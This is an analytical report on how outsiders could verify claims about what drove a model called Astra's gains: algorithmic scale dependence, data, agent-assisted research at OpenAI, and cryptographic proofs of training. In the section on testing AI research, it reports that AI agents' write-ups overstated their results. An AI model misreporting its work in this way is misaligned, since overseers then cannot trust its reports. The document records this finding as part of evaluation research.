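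| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Innovations with the same gain at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the gain. Better data, better tokenisation or many small untested innovations might explain the remaining gap of about 6.5x to the 22,000x total.

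The 88% share from scale-dependent changes is more trustworthy than the 3,360x total. An earlier version of the work gave a total of 6,930x, which still appears in the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference. The share in that version was also close to 90%. In the current version, varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485x to 35,860x, but the same two changes still account for most of the gain.

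In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that scale dependence is probably important but is wary of relying on one paper. Ho mainly doubts the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, because the way gains depend on scale could itself change with scale. The current headline figure stops at 2023, but the compute at that point is still about 10,000 times that of the paper's largest Transformer runs and 100,000 times that of its largest LSTM runs. Finding good settings for Transformers took the field years, so there could also be a much better way to train a large LSTM that nobody has looked for.

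### Old ideas that look like new research

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but more compute each year. Their efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, which shows no progress by that measure.

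An old idea run at larger scale can therefore look like new research. If a developer kept its recipe fixed and used ten times as much compute for each new model, each model's advantage over an LSTM would be more than double the previous model's. An analyst using an LSTM as the baseline would record steady algorithmic progress even though the developer had discovered nothing new. For Astra, the useful baseline is Sol's recipe. Even against that baseline, a component that both models share adds nothing to the measured gain, however many years of research went into it.

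The zero in this example depends on the assumption that the benefit of mixture-of-experts is the same at every scale, which may be wrong. Forethought cites one study that estimates the benefit at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates it at 20x at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the benefit grows with compute.

It's also unclear whether large-scale methods dominate because they are the best available or because developers were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies whose compute was growing had good reason to develop methods that work best in large runs. Under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. If so, the past dependence on scale doesn't show that research would stall without more compute.

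### Which innovations need large compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted innovations by whether they help at every scale or mainly at large scale. From published results, they estimated gains of 20–50x for the Transformer and 7–11x for mixture-of-experts, and classed both as dependent on large compute. They classed rotary encoding and layer normalisation, at about 1.7x each, as helping at every scale.

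They then tested five innovations on small versions of GPT-2. Multi-query attention and sparse attention both reduce the computing resources needed for attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to move information between tokens. FlashAttention does the same calculation as ordinary attention but uses the chip's memory more efficiently.

| Innovation | Expected to need large compute? | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
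|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | No | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | No | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Last three together | No | 3.48x | 1.80x |

A developer that tested sparse attention only on the smaller model would have rejected it, because it nearly doubled the compute needed. On the larger model, it needed almost no extra compute. The real result may be better than the table shows, because the larger sparse-attention model finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54). By the paper's definition, that should mean a gain above 1x, so the calculation seems to contain a mistake.

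The results for the other group don't fit the labels neatly. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding helped at both sizes, but less on the larger model, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The two sizes are too close together to show whether the decline would continue. The gains from the last three innovations barely overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gives 3.65x on the smaller model, close to the measured total of 3.48x. How much the gains overlap evidently depends on which innovations are involved, so an outsider can't apply a standard discount to a developer's list.

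Measuring innovations only in FLOP misses gains in speed. FlashAttention's gain in FLOP is about 1x, meaning almost none, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

### The case for data

If most changes to the model give small gains, better data might explain much of the remaining improvement. Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

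The code of open models fits this view. Türkoğlu found that in a widely used software library, the attention code for Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional setting that is off by default. Such small changes can matter, but data, scale and training procedure seem more likely to explain most of the difference in performance between Qwen3 and the early Llama models.

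In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP |
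|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0x |
| Better model recipe | 3.7x |
| The two gains multiplied | 44x |
| Both changes, measured together | About 15x |

Data gets about two thirds of the credit on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap a lot when measured in compute. The joint gain is 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, which is only a third of what multiplying the separate gains would give.

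The choice of test probably favours data. The 2025 dataset came from a filter trained to pick text that improves model performance, and the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than older web text, but it might have done much better on tests of programming or law.

Filtering may also matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model can learn only part of its data, while a large one has room for almost all of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports this with experiments in which data was scarce. Given enough compute, training on the full pool of web text beat every filter tested. So the gains from some data research shrink with scale, while the Transformer's grow, and a gain measured at 10^19 FLOP could shrink or vanish at Astra's scale.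 However, these experiments cover only the selection of existing text, so they provide little evidence about the synthetic and expert-written data that OpenAI used for Astra.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant. Much of it went into making larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An ablation at a scale where these problems don't occur can't measure the benefit of preventing them.

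*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a broader breakdown with five categories: the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long inputs, optimisation for particular hardware, better data, and changes, such as reasoning, that add abilities and are hard to express as efficiency. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla rebalancing, add up to about 10x.

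As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a project that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in early 2026 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests this split:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600

The total is real, but the four factors are guesses by someone who says they have never trained a language model. They chose the factors to fit the total, and other splits would fit equally well.

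Byrnes gives a useful warning about double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of peak speed. It buys more chips, coordination problems reduce this to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. The company may count the recovery as a 1.5x gain from research. But an outsider who assumes constant utilisation has already included this in the growth in compute, so multiplying that growth by the company's 1.5x counts the recovery twice.

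Ho agrees that better data explains much of the progress. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which data improvements explain better than scale-dependent algorithms do. But Ho isn't convinced that data improvements are large enough to account for the measured rate of progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found extremely fast progress.

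### Post-training is harder to test

Pre-training experiments can use loss as a common measure that is easy to compute. *Athanor* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for post-training recipes, explains that post-training has no equivalent. Its stages optimise different quantities on different scales. Researchers can fit a curve that relates compute to results for one fixed recipe, but they know of no stable law that still holds when the recipe changes, as it does in an ablation.

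*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) partly gets round this by fitting a separate curve to each version of a recipe called ScaleRL. Each curve gives the score that training approaches in the long run and how efficiently it gets there. Separating the two matters because an older method may level off below the newer one's score. No amount of compute would then let it catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain would be infinite or undefined.

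The team reverted one design choice at a time and retrained. The full recipe slightly outperformed the alternatives in either final score or efficiency. The choice of loss function had affected the final score in earlier tests, but changing it within the full recipe made little difference.

How much of the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on scale is still unclear. Forethought thinks a good deal of it probably does, since a model that almost never succeeds at a task gives training almost nothing to reinforce. To test this, an experimenter has to decide how to handle all the earlier choices of data and training, because reinforcement learning comes after every other stage. This uncertainty is a serious gap in the evidence about Astra, because reinforcement learning is one of the three areas of research that OpenAI credits.

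### What an outsider can test

Small experiments on published methods need little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017, and released their code. Costs rise quickly with scale. One of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and cost roughly $100,000. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Astra is about 20,000 times as large, so at the same price per operation a single run would cost around $2 billion, and a full ablation would take at least two runs.

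Even with the money, outsiders would not know what to remove. Latent.Space described Astra as "lightly looped", and anyone can train small models with and without a published looped design. A clear benefit would make it more plausible that looping helped Astra. But OpenAI may use a different version, the effect may change over a 20,000-fold increase in compute, and the benefit may overlap with that of methods OpenAI has not disclosed. For the same reasons, finding no benefit would be weak evidence against OpenAI's claim.

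Outside experiments can better test whether a developer's own research was necessary, because they measure what public knowledge can achieve. Patel and Han's 15x came entirely from public recipes and datasets. Repeating their comparison with the public methods available just before Astra's launch, at several scales and with post-training included, would give an estimate of how much progress OpenAI could have made by copying.

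## Checking claims that earlier models helped build the new one

An earlier model can do some of the work of building its successor, even if the successor inherits none of its weights. If each model speeds up the research behind the next, part of the credit for "years of research" belongs to earlier models.

OpenAI said that other models helped supervise Astra's training, Axios reported. Those models might have scored Astra's answers during reinforcement learning, watched for technical faults in the training run, or looked for cheating. Scoring directly affects what a model learns, while watching for faults mostly saves engineers' time and computing power. An outsider would need to know which job the supervising models did and how a run without them compared.

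The Decoder reported that Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller GPT-5.6 model, by itself and from a fairly underspecified prompt. OpenAI could support this claim by publishing the prompt, Sol's recipe and the scores of a version of Luna post-trained by people. But post-training a smaller model in the same family is probably much easier than finding a better recipe for a new flagship, because the developer already has methods that work for that family.

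The timing also limits how much earlier models can have helped build Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's report that month, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents (models that write and run code on a person's behalf) at the start of the year. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time.

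Suppose Astra drew on two years of research, and agents made researchers 1.5 times as fast throughout the last eight months. Those eight months would then have produced 12 months' worth of research, bringing the total to 28 months' worth. Agents would have contributed the extra 4, or 14%. That estimate is probably too high, given how little researchers used agents in January. Agents' possible share also shrinks as the share of Astra's gain that came from long-running research grows.

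### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's most direct evidence is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. For the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken to do them, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change a success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear. The reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate across all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

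OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so figures from the two reports may not be comparable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results for tasks completed without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). The technology site TechRadar reported the second figure as a 75% failure rate (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The figure doesn't establish that, because some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a person stepped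 in. In the September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The rise from 23% to 46% doesn't necessarily mean that the agents became twice as good, because researchers may have changed what they hand over, as OpenAI cautions. If agents did only the two jobs above, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of their tasks, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement at either job. Something like this may have happened, since the September report shows a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring. But OpenAI also says researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work, and if tasks within each time band became harder, that would hide some of the agents' improvement.

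The harness may have changed too. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), an online digest of research on AI testing, describes a harness change that raised Sol's score on a set of ARC puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. The new harness kept the model's private reasoning between actions and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. So an agent can succeed far more often without any new training.

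OpenAI also says it has achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition allows for human help and does not require the system to succeed most of the time.

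Spending on agents has risen even faster than their success rates. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Emberson of Epoch AI gives the growth rate in the title *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But these figures measure what goes into the research, and they depend on prices. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol, so switching to it could raise spending even if researchers gave agents no more work.

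### Tests of AI doing research

The models that could have helped with Astra look less impressive in independent tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

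This is the most relevant test for Astra, because Sol was the best model OpenAI had released before it. The result makes it unlikely that Sol invented Astra's main training methods by itself. It is much weaker evidence about how much Sol could have helped a researcher who already had a promising idea and needed it coded.

Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. Any success rate that an AI system calculates would therefore be too high if the system relied on the agents' own accounts.

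In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. They then asked those researchers, who were best placed to notice such exaggeration, to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second run with a version of Sol failed in the same ways. The study came out of CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project. *Evaluations and Measurement* notes that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that everyone expected a failure. Still, two questions are too few to estimate a general success rate, and researchers may be hard on work that competes with their own.

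The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar test without internet access, partly because agents in its earlier experiments may have relied too heavily on existing submissions. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled published ones. Human researchers also make much of their progress by combining known ideas, so agents that can only do this could still be very useful.

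None of these tests shows whether an agent is worth its cost. To measure this, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. The budget includes tokens, experiments and human labour. METR applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If agents found the first few improvements for $500 each and then got stuck, they would be the better choice only for a small budget.

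The evidence is also going out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as well. A test of Sol can help an outsider assess what went into Astra, but it may be little help in judging how much Astra can contribute to the next model.

### Signs of a speed-up in the code

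OpenAI develops its Codex agent in a public repository, so outsiders can look for signs of faster work there. Epoch AI collected 7,524 merged pull requests (accepted changes to the code) from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then divided those hours among the days the contributor worked on the change.

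A day with more than 24 hours of estimated work is a sign of AI help, because nobody could do that much unaided.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Share with at least 24 hours of estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (part) | 101 | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (part) | 844 | 8.2% |

The headline increase from 2% to 8% starts from two days out of 101, so the fourfold ratio is very uncertain. There is little doubt that the share rose, though, because it was also low in the next two quarters, and the 8.2% figure represents about 69 days out of 844.

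The level of these estimates is less trustworthy than their trend. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model might put a day's work at 15 hours and another at 37. Epoch AI also had to infer working days from the dates of the changes, so an engineer who worked for a week and recorded everything on Friday would seem to have done it all in one day.

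Even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have skipped some features and built others more simply rather than writing all the same code by hand. Also, Codex is a product, so progress on it may not carry over to training research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts considerably in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Estimates like that usually have to convert something countable, such as lines of code, into research progress.

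Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much this raised researchers' effective output, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled it, though others at METR disagree. The gain in output can be much smaller than the gain in code because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and other work can partly substitute for it, one standard economic model gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3 times the output.

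The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. If agents use twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the model gives 1.7 instead of 2.3. Outsiders can partly check this in a public repository like Codex, but not in Anthropic's private code.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on work that agents make five times faster. That work now takes 3.2 hours and the other 24 hours are unchanged, so the same week's research takes 27.2 hours:

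speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) ≈ 1.47

Research is about 1.5 times as fast, not five times. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 1.67 times as fast. The work that agents can't speed up has grown from 60% to 88% of the researcher's time. OpenAI similarly says in its September report that the least automatable tasks will increasingly be the bottleneck.

A success rate is another step away from a speed-up, because people have to check the results and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, delegating and checking it takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours. If such tasks make up 40% of the researcher's work, the results are:

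| Agent's success rate | Average time per task | Speed-up on these tasks | Speed-up of all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07x | 1.03x |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4x | 1.13x |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7x | 1.33x |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 6x | 1.5x |

On these invented assumptions, the doubling that OpenAI reported would make research only about 10% faster. The calculation understates the gain in some ways, since a failed attempt often leaves something useful and a researcher can run several agents at once. It also assumes a fixed mix of work, but researchers might write much more code and spend less time deciding which code to write. In that case, under the same economic model as before, making 40% of the work five times faster would multiply output by 5^0.4, or about 1.9.

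By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is not equivalent to having four times as many researchers, because someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell, in a report for Epoch AI, argues that the need for this coordination could hold back progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

Waiting for compute reduces the speed-up further. In Greenblatt's model, which uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, making labour 1.47 times as productive makes research only 1.24 times as fast if compute stays the same. Kwa's doubling would shrink to a speed-up of about 1.5x.

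Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's researchers were short of chips. On 7 August, the company restricted work on Astra because of concerns about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. Some of those may have been low-value experiments they would otherwise have skipped, but the episode suggests that writing experiments faster would partly have meant more experiments waiting for chips.

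OpenAI's survey of its researchers points to a similar speed-up. To keep frontier coding agents, the median respondent would sacrifice 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. In Greenblatt's model, the first answer implies that agents make research 1.17 times as fast, and the second 1.32 times. Changing the model's exponents to 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute brings both estimates to about 1.23 times. The choice was hypothetical, and people who have reorganised their work around a tool may overestimate how much they would lose without it. Still, a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3 times is much smaller than the growth in agent use might suggest.

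### Telling a speed-up from more staff and more chips

A developer's research can speed up for reasons other than AI help. If a company had 1.5 times as many researchers and three times the research compute, Greenblatt's model would predict about twice as much progress even without agents. OpenAI's research compute may well have tripled during 2025. Its experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. Staff numbers and assignments change too. Contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September, which OpenAI links partly to hiring and transfers.

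OpenAI reports that researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of its main internal channels, and that one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. More staff and more experiments should have produced more questions, so agents were probably answering some of them. These small changes are among the more convincing signs in OpenAI's reports. They are good evidence that agents saved time on troubleshooting, but they don't show how much faster research went as a whole.

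| What would distinguish a real speed-up | What it would rule out | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| More successful research per person, with the same compute per person | Hiring and extra chips | Rough estimates of staff and compute, but no count of successful research |
| Tasks assigned at random to people with and without agents | Differences in staff, compute and choice of task | The results, if the developer publishes them |
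| Larger gains in teams that adopted agents earlier, with compute held equal | Improvements that affected the whole company | Public projects such as Codex, which are mostly engineering |
| Software progress that accelerates after agent use takes off, by more than staff and compute predict | Steady progress from larger budgets | Scores and compute estimates for released models, months later |

Only the last row measures progress in the models themselves. Astra's September score on Epoch AI's index was roughly on the field's existing trend from GPT-5, which is only weak evidence against a speed-up, because agent use took off so late in Astra's development that most of any speed-up would appear in later models.

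Outsiders can also test Sol directly, since it is publicly available. They can choose research problems from after its training data ends, set a fixed budget for experiments, and compare the results of Sol alone, researchers alone, and researchers with Sol. The results of researchers with Sol matter most for Astra, since OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This test would not cover unreleased models or early versions of Astra that may have helped with the work, but it would give an estimate of Sol's contribution without relying on OpenAI's own grading.

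## What can be checked only with access inside the developer

Outsiders can estimate Astra's training compute only to within a factor of about ten, and they know almost nothing about how its recipe differs from Sol's. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three paragraphs long and contains no compute figure. Most of it would apply to any of the company's recent reasoning models.

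OpenAI's internal records could answer most of the open questions:

| Question | Record that would answer it | How an auditor would use it |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute did each final run use? | Job logs showing chips, hours and utilisation | Add up the operations and compare the total with electricity use |
| What changed between the recipes? | Version histories of the training code, settings and data mix | List every difference between Sol and Astra |
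| How much did each change contribute? | All internal ablations, including unfavourable ones | Check whether OpenAI's public account fits the full set of results |
| When and where did the ideas originate? | Dated research logs | Compare the dates with those of published papers |
| Which projects failed? | A register of projects with their staff and compute | Calculate how many of the bets paid off |

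The job logs would supply b, the growth in training compute, which is half of what the formula for causal share requires. The other half is g, the new recipe's gain. The best evidence for g would be Sol's recipe rerun beside Astra's at several scales. OpenAI may already have something like this, since developers normally test a new recipe on smaller runs before paying for a full-size one. Suppose the results looked like this:

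| Compute with Astra's recipe (FLOP) | Compute Sol's recipe needs to match it (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 2.0x |
| 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5x |
| 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1x |

In this invented example, the gain grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. Astra's actual run probably used around 10^27 FLOP, three tenfold steps above 10^24. The gain for Astra would be 3.1x if it stopped growing at 10^24, and about 6x if the trend continued. If Astra used twice as much compute as Sol, according to the job logs, the recipe's share of the improvement would be 62% in the first case and 72% in the second. The extrapolation adds serious uncertainty, but the result is still far more precise than any estimate an outsider can calculate.

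At the price per operation of Allen-Zhu's runs, three runs of each recipe at these scales would cost about $4.4 million, compared with roughly $2 billion for one run of Astra's size. An auditor should also insist on retuning, which would add to the cost. OpenAI's engineers have had good reason to tune the new recipe and little reason to improve the old one, so a comparison without retuning would favour Astra.

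Small reruns are less informative about post-training, since the benefit of reinforcement learning may depend heavily on scale. If OpenAI kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of each base model from the end of pre-training, it could apply each model's post-training to each base and compare all four combinations without repeating any pre-training. If Sol's base with Astra's post-training nearly matched Astra, new pre-training would account for little of the improvement. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because it might only mean that the two parts didn't suit each other.

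Ablations are more useful for ranking the changes than for adding up their gains, because the gains overlap. An auditor should take the total gain from the reruns instead.

Research logs would help check the claims about "years" and "big bets". A 2024 proposal in which researchers requested a large share of OpenAI's chips for an idea they said might fail would be good evidence of a bet. The logs might also show that a team started work on a method the week after someone else published it, which would weaken any claim that the gain required OpenAI's own research. But the logs couldn't settle that claim, because they don't show what OpenAI could have built from public methods alone.

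### Proving what happened in a training run

Records can be incomplete, and a developer could alter them before an auditor arrives. Several technical schemes are meant to make a training record hard to fake.

In proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which examples it used at each step, and a hash of those examples. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data change. The developer then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and can have it timestamped. The verifier does the following:

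1. Check the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test can show whether they look it. If they came from an earlier model, the developer must supply a proof for that model too.
2. Find the largest changes between saved sets of weights, because errors in a forged record are easiest to detect there.
3. Retrain the model over those stretches, using the recorded data and settings.
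4. Accept the record if the results match within a tolerance, which allows for small differences between chips.

The first step would establish whether Astra started from random weights or from an earlier model's. OpenAI's EU training-data summary comes close to showing this. The main burden on the developer is storage. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes, so a thousand saved copies would take 2 petabytes. Large training runs save checkpoints anyway, although not necessarily that many.

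Forging a proof can take less work than training the model, contrary to what Jia and colleagues argued. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented such forgeries, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reduced the work further. Broadly, the forger starts with the finished weights and constructs a false history that seems to lead to them. The 2022 paper concludes that a provably secure version will require a better theory of how training works. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) sets the easier goal of making cheating unprofitable for rational attackers.

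These attacks mostly concern someone who has obtained a model and wants to pass it off as their own. An auditor of OpenAI would instead worry that the company, which certainly trained Astra, could misreport the data or the compute. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a scheme for this case, called proof of training data. The scheme has to withstand a cheat with plenty of computing power, such as the developer itself.

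The developer gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints. A hash of the whole dataset determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single example would change the entire order, so it is very hard to construct a second dataset that leads to the same model.

The verifier then looks for signs of recent memorisation. A model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data the developer says came immediately before it. If this effect is missing, or the weights jump, the verifier reruns that part of the training.

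Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. For Astra, by Epoch AI's estimate, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Such an audit would be expensive for a nonprofit but not for OpenAI.

In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the tests detected a record combined from two runs, made-up checkpoints and false claims about how much data the model had been trained on. The tests could miss a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few places. Choi and colleagues also warn that a developer might hide a change by misreporting the learning rate.

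The scheme's most important gap for Astra is that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The model generates much of its own training material during that stage, so nobody can specify the data and their order in advance.

### Later schemes

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update instead of occasional checkpoints. A program running beside the training job takes a compact fingerprint of the weights after each update, adds it to a signed log, and replays a random sample of updates to check them. The verifier can then check the log without repeating the training or seeing the method.

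Replaying a small sample works well against large deceptions. Suppose the program replays 1% of updates and catches every false one it replays. The chance of catching a developer that falsified 100 updates is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 false updates, it is over 99%.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main test, on a 2-billion-parameter model, it increased training time by at most 19%. The same slowdown on a $2 billion run would cost up to $380 million, though the overhead might be quite different at that scale. A developer would be unlikely to spend that much to make a launch post more credible. The faster version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with an obfuscated program running on its own machines.

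A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses such proofs to show that a developer followed declared data rules during fine-tuning, without revealing the examples. Proving a whole training run is much harder. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, training is orders of magnitude more complex to prove than a single use of a finished model. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with just 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient proof of training for large language models.

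Proving a result takes less work than proving every step that led to it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The work these proofs require doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

### What a certified run can't prove

All these schemes cover training runs that took place, but a claim that a method improved a model also depends on what a run without that method would have produced, and that run may never have happened. A perfect record of Astra's training could establish its starting weights, data and compute, and that OpenAI used a certain new method throughout. It could not establish whether the method made Astra much better or had no effect.

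Certification can still strengthen a causal claim by ruling out other explanations. Liu and Sharma argue that people would have more reason to believe developers' claims about better algorithms if developers could prove which data they used. Such proof would help because undeclared data, including the test questions, is a common alternative explanation for a gain.

A developer could also certify both runs in an experiment that compares two training recipes. If OpenAI certified a run of Sol's recipe and a run of Astra's at 10^24 FLOP, and then proved both scores, anyone could compare them without seeing either recipe. The proof would not show whether OpenAI had tuned Sol's recipe properly, so an auditor who understands training would have to look at the settings. It also would not show whether OpenAI had run the comparison ten times and published the best result. OpenAI could address this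 by announcing the planned runs in advance and certifying all of them.

### Who could get access now

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In addition to the public training-data summary, Annex XI of the Act requires developers to document the computing power used for training, the training methods, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The Commission can request these documents. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.

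The Commission could therefore learn b for Sol and Astra, and possibly the list of changes between them. But the Act lets it evaluate models to check compliance and investigate systemic risks, not to work out why models improve. The Act also requires it to protect trade secrets, so the public might never see the figures.

Some access is voluntary. The Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to the model Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The next day, President Trump signed an order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. Both arrangements responded to concern about what such models can do. Outsiders can learn little from access to a finished model about how its developer improved it.

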